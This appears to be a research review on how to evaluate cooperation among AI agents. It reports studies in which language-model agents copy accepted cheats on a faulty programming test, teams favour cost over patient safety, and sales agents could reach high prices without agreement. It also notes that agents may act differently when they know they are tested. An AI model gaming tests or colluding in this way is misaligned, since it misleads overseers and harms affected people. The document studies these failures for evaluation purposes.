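All nine Haiku agents chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. Seven agents at A and two at B would have completed eight. Selfishness can't explain their choice, because a selfish agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have chosen B, where it was certain to succeed, over a 6/9 chance of success at A. The agents had received the same prompt and reasoned alike. If each had independently chosen A with probability 7/9, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

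All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after seeing the shared record. Two of the models spread their requests more evenly when each agent was given a different number, with no explanation of its purpose, than when every agent was given the same number. Agents that share a model and a prompt lack a source of variety that a mixed population would have, so filling an environment with such agents may cause capacity to go unused.

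### Cheating that spreads through a team

Reports of harmful group behavior deserve the same questions as reports of cooperation, since designers choose the teams, tasks and instructions there too. Three studies from October and November 2026 differ in how widely they looked:

| Study | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in teams | Six commercial and two open models, but only one in 14 of 17 experiments | Programming problems with a faulty test |
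| Safety in teams | Five, all from Anthropic | Two software tasks and ten consulting tasks |
| One agent per user | Five, from three developers | 77 scenarios in four environments |

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies agents solving programming problems in which one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test, so an agent that followed them could not pass every test. They also told agents to report any task they could not complete.

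Agents in teams first cheated because of a sentence in their prompt, although Vaid writes that cheating "emerges spontaneously". The sentence told them that the system accepts any program that passes the tests they can see. Among agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 33 percent of those in teams, even in the first round, when no teammate's work was visible. In a further experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given the sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

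The spread of cheating is better supported. Vaid planted accepted cheats in the record of teammates' work and counted how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Testing more than one model therefore changed the conclusion, because exposure to cheating does not lead every agent to cheat. Which model cheats more also varies between experiments. Vaid cites one by other researchers in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

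When the record listed a cheat as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. Changing only this label, by adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance, lowered copying to 68 percent, so agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. Most still copied the cheat, probably because the record also showed them how to pass a test that correct code always failed. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 percent did when the record listed it as accepted.

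Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbors' work. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On a second, none of 3,055 agents cheated, a result the paper's abstract does not mention. The carryover of cheating to new tasks was also limited. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

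Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, recording the design, sample size, main outcome and predictions in the project's files before each began. This makes it much less likely that Vaid chose favorable measures after seeing the results. The environments still lacked variety, since every task was a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass.

### Teams compared with single agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked whether a team of agents acts as safely as one agent running the same model. In their main task, agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

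The researchers chose two goals that no program could meet at once. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 percent of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445. Keeping the average within $1,000 allows at most 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would catch only half the cases. The safety score therefore measures which of two explicit instructions the agents favored.

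A single agent usually favored safety more than a team of one manager and eight programmers did. The size of the gap varied with the model and the task.

| Model | Sepsis task | News recommendation task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
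| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

In the recommendation task, the popular articles that agents had an incentive to promote were mostly misinformation. A researcher who had used only the sepsis task might have concluded that stronger models make less safe teams, but in the recommendation task the strongest model was the least affected. Srinivasan and colleagues rightly conclude that neither single-agent tests nor a small gap on one task can predict how a team will behave on another. They chose both software tasks because earlier work had found a gap there, so the results don't show how common such gaps are.

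The researchers attribute the single agent's advantage to diffusion of responsibility in teams. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message each other. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix harm they noticed. In the sepsis task, the estimated advantage of a single agent fell from 24 to 4 percentage points once the researchers accounted for these behaviors. The pattern was weaker in the recommendation task, where it held consistently for only one model.

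Experiments that changed how teams were organized give stronger evidence than this statistical adjustment. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. In most cases, teams came close to the safety of single agents when the manager wrote a safety document first and one programmer was in charge of safety, with authority to change any file. Much of the unsafe behavior therefore came from how the designers had divided the work.

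### One agent for each user

In the two studies above, teammates worked toward the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent its own user and made the users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. It compared these teams with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. For the clinic, this is the percentage of urgent patients booked in time with the patients they displaced also given new appointments.

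| Environment | Coordinator | Team that can talk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| Merge queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic | 84, 74 | 71, 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. The difference was in the same direction in four environments, with models from several developers, so it is much harder to attribute to one badly chosen task.

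The ability to exchange messages had opposite effects in different environments. In the computing-budget environment, teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved only 7 and 2 percent of the best outcome. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0 percent of the time without messages and 69.5 percent with them. Agents in the clinic could also pass on information through patient notes that all of them could read.

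Instructions could even reverse the gap between teams and the coordinator. In the clinic, many agents offered urgent patients a later date or other advice instead of moving a routine appointment. When the researchers told every agent not to do this, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator. This shows that the original gap was not a fixed property of the models, but it doesn't show that teams are better when both get the same instructions, because the coordinator had not received them.

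Part of the failure in the group orders and bookings came from the message-delivery software, because an agent could place the order before a message had reached it. Agents had sent the user's request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of completed episodes, but that agent had the request in view in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent in unchanged reruns.

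## Tests for a claim that cooperation generalizes

Paliskara and colleagues showed with their clinic agents that a few added instructions can change how well agents cooperate. A score from one version of an environment is therefore weak evidence of how agents will treat others in the next version. How much more testing researchers need depends on what they want to claim and on what happens if they are wrong.

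### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each row of this table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence to add |
|---|---|
| The agents cooperated in this environment | Repeated training runs, a measure that fits the word "cooperated", and simple baselines |
| A named ability or mechanism produced the cooperation | Experiments that remove or change it |
| The agents cooperate over a stated range of environments | Tests drawn at random from that range |
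| The agents carry cooperation to new partners and new environments | Partners and environments that neither the agents nor their developers have seen |
| People can rely on the cooperation in deployment | Tests of the complete system, effects on everyone involved, and a failure rate low enough for the stakes |

How much evidence a claim needs depends on the stakes as well as the wording. A researcher choosing the next experiment can act on a single promising result, since a mistake wastes only a few weeks. A company that lets agents sign contracts without human review needs to know how often the agents fail and who covers the losses.

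### Whether the test measures cooperation

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the thing the test is named after. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests for language models. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

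*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the main kinds of evidence for tests of AI agents. Applied to cooperation, they lead to three questions:

- **Content:** Does the test cover everything the claim covers, such as restraint, helping and keeping agreements, or only the part that is easiest to count?
- **Criterion:** Does the score predict something outside the test, such as how well partners do in a later game?
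- **Convergent and discriminant evidence:** Does the score agree with other tests of cooperation, and does it differ from tests of general skill?

A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure without anyone noticing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. One test of social bias ranked models more like tests of reasoning did than like other tests of bias did. Cooperation scores have similar problems. *Not a Monolith* (2026) points out that in some studies, a tool from each model's provider turns the model's strategy into code, so bad code can make a model appear uncooperative.

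A group's score can also hide how its members behave. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language-model agents with people in social dilemmas played on networks, and reports a "macro-micro dissociation" between the group's level of cooperation and individual behavior. Reproducing the score doesn't solve these problems because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can reproduce a score reliably while missing much of what it is supposed to measure.

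Researchers who want to identify the abilities a test requires should label its tasks before seeing any results. *Beyond the high score*, which selected its labels afterwards, recommends that future contests also use labels associated with lower scores. Labeling in advance prevents the scores from influencing the labels, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct. When two of Bean and colleagues' expert reviewers classified the same papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least two people should therefore label each task independently and publish their disagreements.

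### What each test can rule out

**Varying payoffs and scarcity** reveals cooperation that depends on a convenient setting. This test is most informative where theory predicts a change in behavior. For example, a self-interested agent facing tit-for-tat should stop cooperating once the chance of another round falls below a certain threshold, so researchers can lower the chance past that point. If cooperation ends there, the agent is probably following its incentives. If it continues, the agent may have some concern for its partner, or it may cooperate whatever happens. Testing it with a partner that always defects would help distinguish these explanations.

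**Simple baselines** test whether a task requires the ability that a high score is supposed to demonstrate. If a memoryless agent does as well as one with memory, as in the Coin Game, a high score isn't evidence that agents remember and reciprocate. Similarly, if an agent without observations does as well as one with them, a high score isn't evidence that agents respond to their teammates. A hard-coded policy shows how well an agent can do using only a programmer's knowledge of one game. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) recommends tuning all baselines with the same amount of computation, since otherwise a baseline may do badly only because it was tuned less.

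**Intervening on messages or partners** distinguishes real influence from patterns that only look like it. Researchers can scramble messages to test communication, or test reciprocity by replacing the partner with a program that cooperates or defects at random. In ordinary play, both agents may defect because food has run out, which would look like retaliation. A random partner's choices don't depend on the food supply, so any difference in how the agent responds to cooperation and defection must come from what the partner did.

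Testing with **held-out partners** shows whether cooperation depends on conventions or habits that work only among agents trained together. Renamed copies of the agent don't count as held-out partners. The partners should include some that make mistakes, some that exploit others and some that are easy to exploit.

Researchers also need to publish results for each kind of partner. Tewolde and colleagues explain that in games where interests partly conflict, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population. An agent that exploits naive partners, for example, would score higher in a population with more of them.

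Testing agents in **held-out environments** can show whether they have learned only the rules of one world. *Melting Pot 2.0* deliberately omits this test. New maps of a familiar game aren't enough, because the rules stay the same. Researchers should change the partners and the rules separately before changing both, since they can't tell which change caused a failure in the combined test.

**Measuring returns to everyone affected** catches exploitation that would look like success if only the agents' own score were measured, such as the harm to background players in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. Those affected can include people who aren't players, such as the customers of firms that keep prices high. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how sales agents could reach such prices without any agreement, because each finds that rivals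 match its price cuts and often follow its price rises.

### Training runs and uncertainty

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games to measure how much results vary between training runs. They then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs, treating each set as a separate study. Published scores, mostly from three to ten runs, were far too high or too low for some algorithms. One algorithm that had seemed worse than another was probably better.

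They recommend reporting a range of plausible scores, which researchers can calculate as follows:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study had, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from these runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

With ten runs per game, these ranges were about as reliable as they should be, but with three they were too narrow. However, the ten runs per game covered 26 games, giving 260 scores, while a study that runs a single social dilemma ten times has only ten scores.

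Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few extreme results from distorting a comparison of algorithms, but it can hide the failures that matter for safety. Suppose agents cooperate in every round in eight of ten training runs and never in the other two. The ordinary mean cooperation rate is 0.8, although no run scored near that. The interquartile mean drops two runs at each end and gives 1. A graph of the share of runs above each possible score, which they also recommend, works better here because it would show that a fifth of the runs ended in complete defection.

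Multi-agent researchers have often reported less than this. Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on agents that share a reward and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They propose a protocol of ten training runs, 32 test episodes at each checkpoint and 95 percent confidence intervals.

Gorsane and colleagues also showed that the choice of tasks can decide a result. On 14 StarCraft maps, the algorithm QMIX beat an older one, VDN. On six of those maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Gorsane and colleagues therefore want environment designers to fix a compulsory set of tasks. They could do this reanalysis only because the benchmark's creators had published their raw data, which supports the argument in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) for releasing every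 individual result.

More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. *Melting Pot 2.0* trained each method three times per substrate. A million more episodes with those agents would measure their behavior precisely, but wouldn't show how agents from a fourth run would behave. The same applies to language models, because a released model usually comes from a single training process. Repeated trials with it support claims about that model under the prompts tested, but not about its developer's training method.

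### What a perfect record can establish

Suppose an agent fails a fraction p of all the tests in some large collection. If researchers draw n tests independently and at random, the chance that the agent passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is high, a perfect record is very unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a perfect record falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

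| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 51 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The final of the 2023 Melting Pot contest had 51 scenarios, and the 2024 Concordia contest had 14. If scenarios are treated as independent samples, an agent that passed all 14 in Concordia could still have a true failure rate of almost one in five, the upper 95 percent confidence bound. For an agent that passed all 51 in Melting Pot, that bound would be 6 percent, and a single failure would raise it to 9 percent.

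The 51 scenarios weren't independent, however, because they came from only four substrates. Scenarios in Cleanup share the same river, apples and actions. An agent that never learns to clean will probably fail many of them, and an agent with a good routine will probably pass many, so each further Cleanup scenario adds less information. A standard approximation for the number of independent tests that such a set is worth is

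n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of scenarios per substrate, here 12.75, and ρ measures how closely results within a substrate agree.

| Agreement within a substrate (ρ) | Equivalent independent tests | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

The row that applies depends on the claim as well as the data. If researchers claim only that their agents cope with new partners in these four games, the games are fixed and the scenarios matter more as evidence. But if they claim that the agents will cooperate in other games, they have observed only four games.

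Even 53 percent isn't a valid bound for deployment, because the organizers of both contests picked the games and partners instead of drawing them at random from the situations that deployed agents will meet. This is normal practice; only 17 percent of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling of tasks.

Tests can greatly underestimate how often an agent will fail in deployment. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of situations like those in the tests, but a fifth of the situations in deployment are of a kind no designer thought of, and it fails in all of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%, yet more tests from the original collection would still give an estimate of about 1%. Partners that search for an agent's weaknesses raise the rate further, since they will bring about the situations in which it fails.

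Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behavior across prompts that differ only in how they describe the situation, for example as an evaluation, real use or unmonitored operation. If the description changes how the agent treats its partners, even many passed tests are poor evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

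### What public bodies ask for

The Cooperative AI Foundation's survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that today's AI systems are "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact. It calls for tests of how well models cooperate, and for studies of how closely such tests match real deployments. The survey also says this work is difficult because researchers are still working out how harm would come about, and because competing developers may need to test their agents together but be reluctant to share commercially sensitive information.

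Official guidance has since become more specific. The report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, starts from the point that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together. Its recommendations depend on who controls the agents:

| Who runs the agents | Recommended testing |
|---|---|
| One organization | Test the complete system, starting with few agents and limited actions, and deliberately introduce faults such as delayed replies or missing agents |
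| Several organizations with shared rules | Make joint tests in a shared environment a condition of taking part |
| Anyone, with no common authority | Test against capable, hostile partners and keep updating the tests |

The last row reflects how quickly an open environment can change. In the report's example, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, dozens of agents compete for the same places and have adapted their strategies, so the original test result no longer applies.

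*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a non-binding scientific consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists adversarial testing of agents working together among its priorities. A companion report on managing agents draws on the practices of leading developers. Its ten principles include validated deployment and multi-agent stability, and it describes practices for multi-agent systems as still an area of research.

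The European Union comes closer to a legal requirement. Developers can comply with its AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though they may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four risks that these providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Failure to cooperate with other agents isn't one of them, but providers must also look for other systemic risks and consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A tendency to collude or exploit could therefore come under the code if a provider identified it as a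 systemic risk.

A developer who wants to claim that its agents cooperate has no agreed test to pass. Reid and colleagues still listed methods and standards for multi-agent evaluation as an open problem in August 2026, and described a "wide validity gap" between tests and deployment. Adopting an existing benchmark may not solve this. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that most never state the requirements they test.

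### Objections to a demanding standard

The most practical objection to these tests is the amount of computing they require. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and testing groups of agents multiplies the work. Six models can form 126 different groups of four, including groups with copies of the same model, and 20 models can form 8,855.

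But researchers don't have to test every group. The upper bound on the failure rate depends on the number of random draws, so 59 randomly chosen groups without a failure give a bound of 5 percent whether there are 126 possible groups or 8,855. Bean and colleagues similarly argue that a small, well-sampled set of tasks can be cheaper and more valid than a large one. Researchers can also start with simple baselines, which may refute a claim before anyone pays for larger tests. They usually can't afford to train a frontier model ten times, so they have to limit the claim to the model they have.

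A deeper objection is that there is no agreed distribution of environments to sample from. Nobody can list all the situations in which agents might cooperate or say how common each one is. For a limited deployment, developers can sample from records of past activity, such as a marketplace's transactions. Elsewhere, they can publish the range of environments they sampled and let others dispute it. Gorsane and colleagues endorse an older proposal to tune and test algorithms on separate samples from the same defined set of environments, which at least makes the range explicit. None of these methods gives a failure rate for an open environment that keeps changing. In that case, developers can only make narrower claims and monitor the agents after release.

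Generating environments automatically reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. OpenSocialJax, for example, draws its worlds at random, so nobody picks the individual tests, but the people who wrote the generator decided which objects exist, what agents can do to each other and which outcomes to measure. If agents can't make promises in these worlds, testing them in more worlds won't show whether they keep promises. In the earlier calculation, all the worlds from one generator may belong to a single cluster. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that the value of simulated partners depends heavily on what their designers assume about real ones.

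As a partial remedy, a second team can write its own generator without seeing the first, and the developers can reserve the new generator for testing. If agents do well in the first team's worlds and badly in the second's, they have probably learned the first team's assumptions. But two teams with similar training may overlook the same things. Records of real failures would help expose such gaps, though Reid and colleagues report that such records remain scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations.

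Finally, strict standards could discourage exploratory work. Much of what researchers know about why agents cooperate comes from small studies of a single game, and few of these would exist if each had needed 299 held-out environments. Gorsane and colleagues, who want more tests of generalization, still defend traditional fixed environments for small, precise steps. If the standard depends on how broad the claim is, a study of one game needs only enough evidence to support a claim about that game. Agarwal and colleagues concede that more rigor usually means "more nuanced and tempered claims". Such claims attract less attention, which gives researchers a reason to avoid rigor unless journals and conferences require it.

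### From "our agents reciprocate" to a safety report

Suppose a company trains agents to book loading docks at a warehouse. Each agent acts for one trucking firm and can give up its slot when another agent requests it. Doing so delays its own firm a little but saves the other firm more time. In a simulation, two agents trained together grant 90 percent of each other's requests, and the company announces that its agents reciprocate. This example and the results that follow are invented.

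The 90 percent figure doesn't show reciprocity, because agents that granted almost every request would get the same score. So far, the company can say that two agents trained together granted most of each other's requests in one simulated warehouse.

To test for reciprocity, the company replaces one agent with a program that grants or refuses requests at random. The other agent then grants 88 percent of requests after the program grants one and 40 percent after it refuses one. A version of the agent without memory grants about 70 percent in both cases, so an agent can't tell from the warehouse's current state what its partner did. When the company repeats the training ten times, agents from eight runs respond this way, and agents from the other two grant nearly every request.

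The company can now say that its method produced reciprocity in eight of ten runs in this simulation, but it should specify that this was direct reciprocity, the only kind it tested. *SODE* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, distinguishes direct reciprocity, where an agent responds to how its partner has treated it, from indirect reciprocity, where the agent responds to how its partner has treated others.

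Next, it chooses one trained agent to deploy and defines the range it cares about: 2 to 20 docks, light to heavy traffic, and delays that cost firms between $10 and $200 an hour. Before testing, it decides that to pass, the agent must grant requests at least 20 percentage points more often after a favor than after a refusal. It draws 59 combinations at random, and the agent passes in all of them. This supports a failure rate of at most 5 percent within that range, with the partners used in the tests.

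An outside team then builds 20 warehouses with different booking rules and supplies partners the company has never seen. The agent passes in 17, so its observed failure rate is 15 percent, and the upper bound is 34 percent even if the warehouses are treated as a random sample. In all three failures, replies sometimes arrive late. The agent counts a late reply as a refusal and refuses the next request, its partner does the same, and neither grants another request that day. This problem could not have appeared in a test where replies always arrived on time.

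The outside team also measures how long everyone waits. Firms with agents save an average of nine minutes per delivery. The agents do reciprocate, but because they pass good slots among themselves, drivers without an agent wait 12 minutes longer.

An honest entry in the company's safety report would read roughly as follows:

In 17 of 20 simulated warehouses built by an outside team, the deployed agent granted more requests from partners that had granted its own. In the other three, late replies led to repeated refusals. Drivers without agents waited 12 minutes longer on average. The company has not tested the agent against partners that try to exploit it, and does not rely on reciprocity to prevent harm.

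The last sentence commits the company to safeguards outside the agent. The company could reserve some docks for drivers without agents and send a dispute to a person after three refusals in a row. Those rules would change the environment again, so the company would need to repeat the outside team's tests with them in place.
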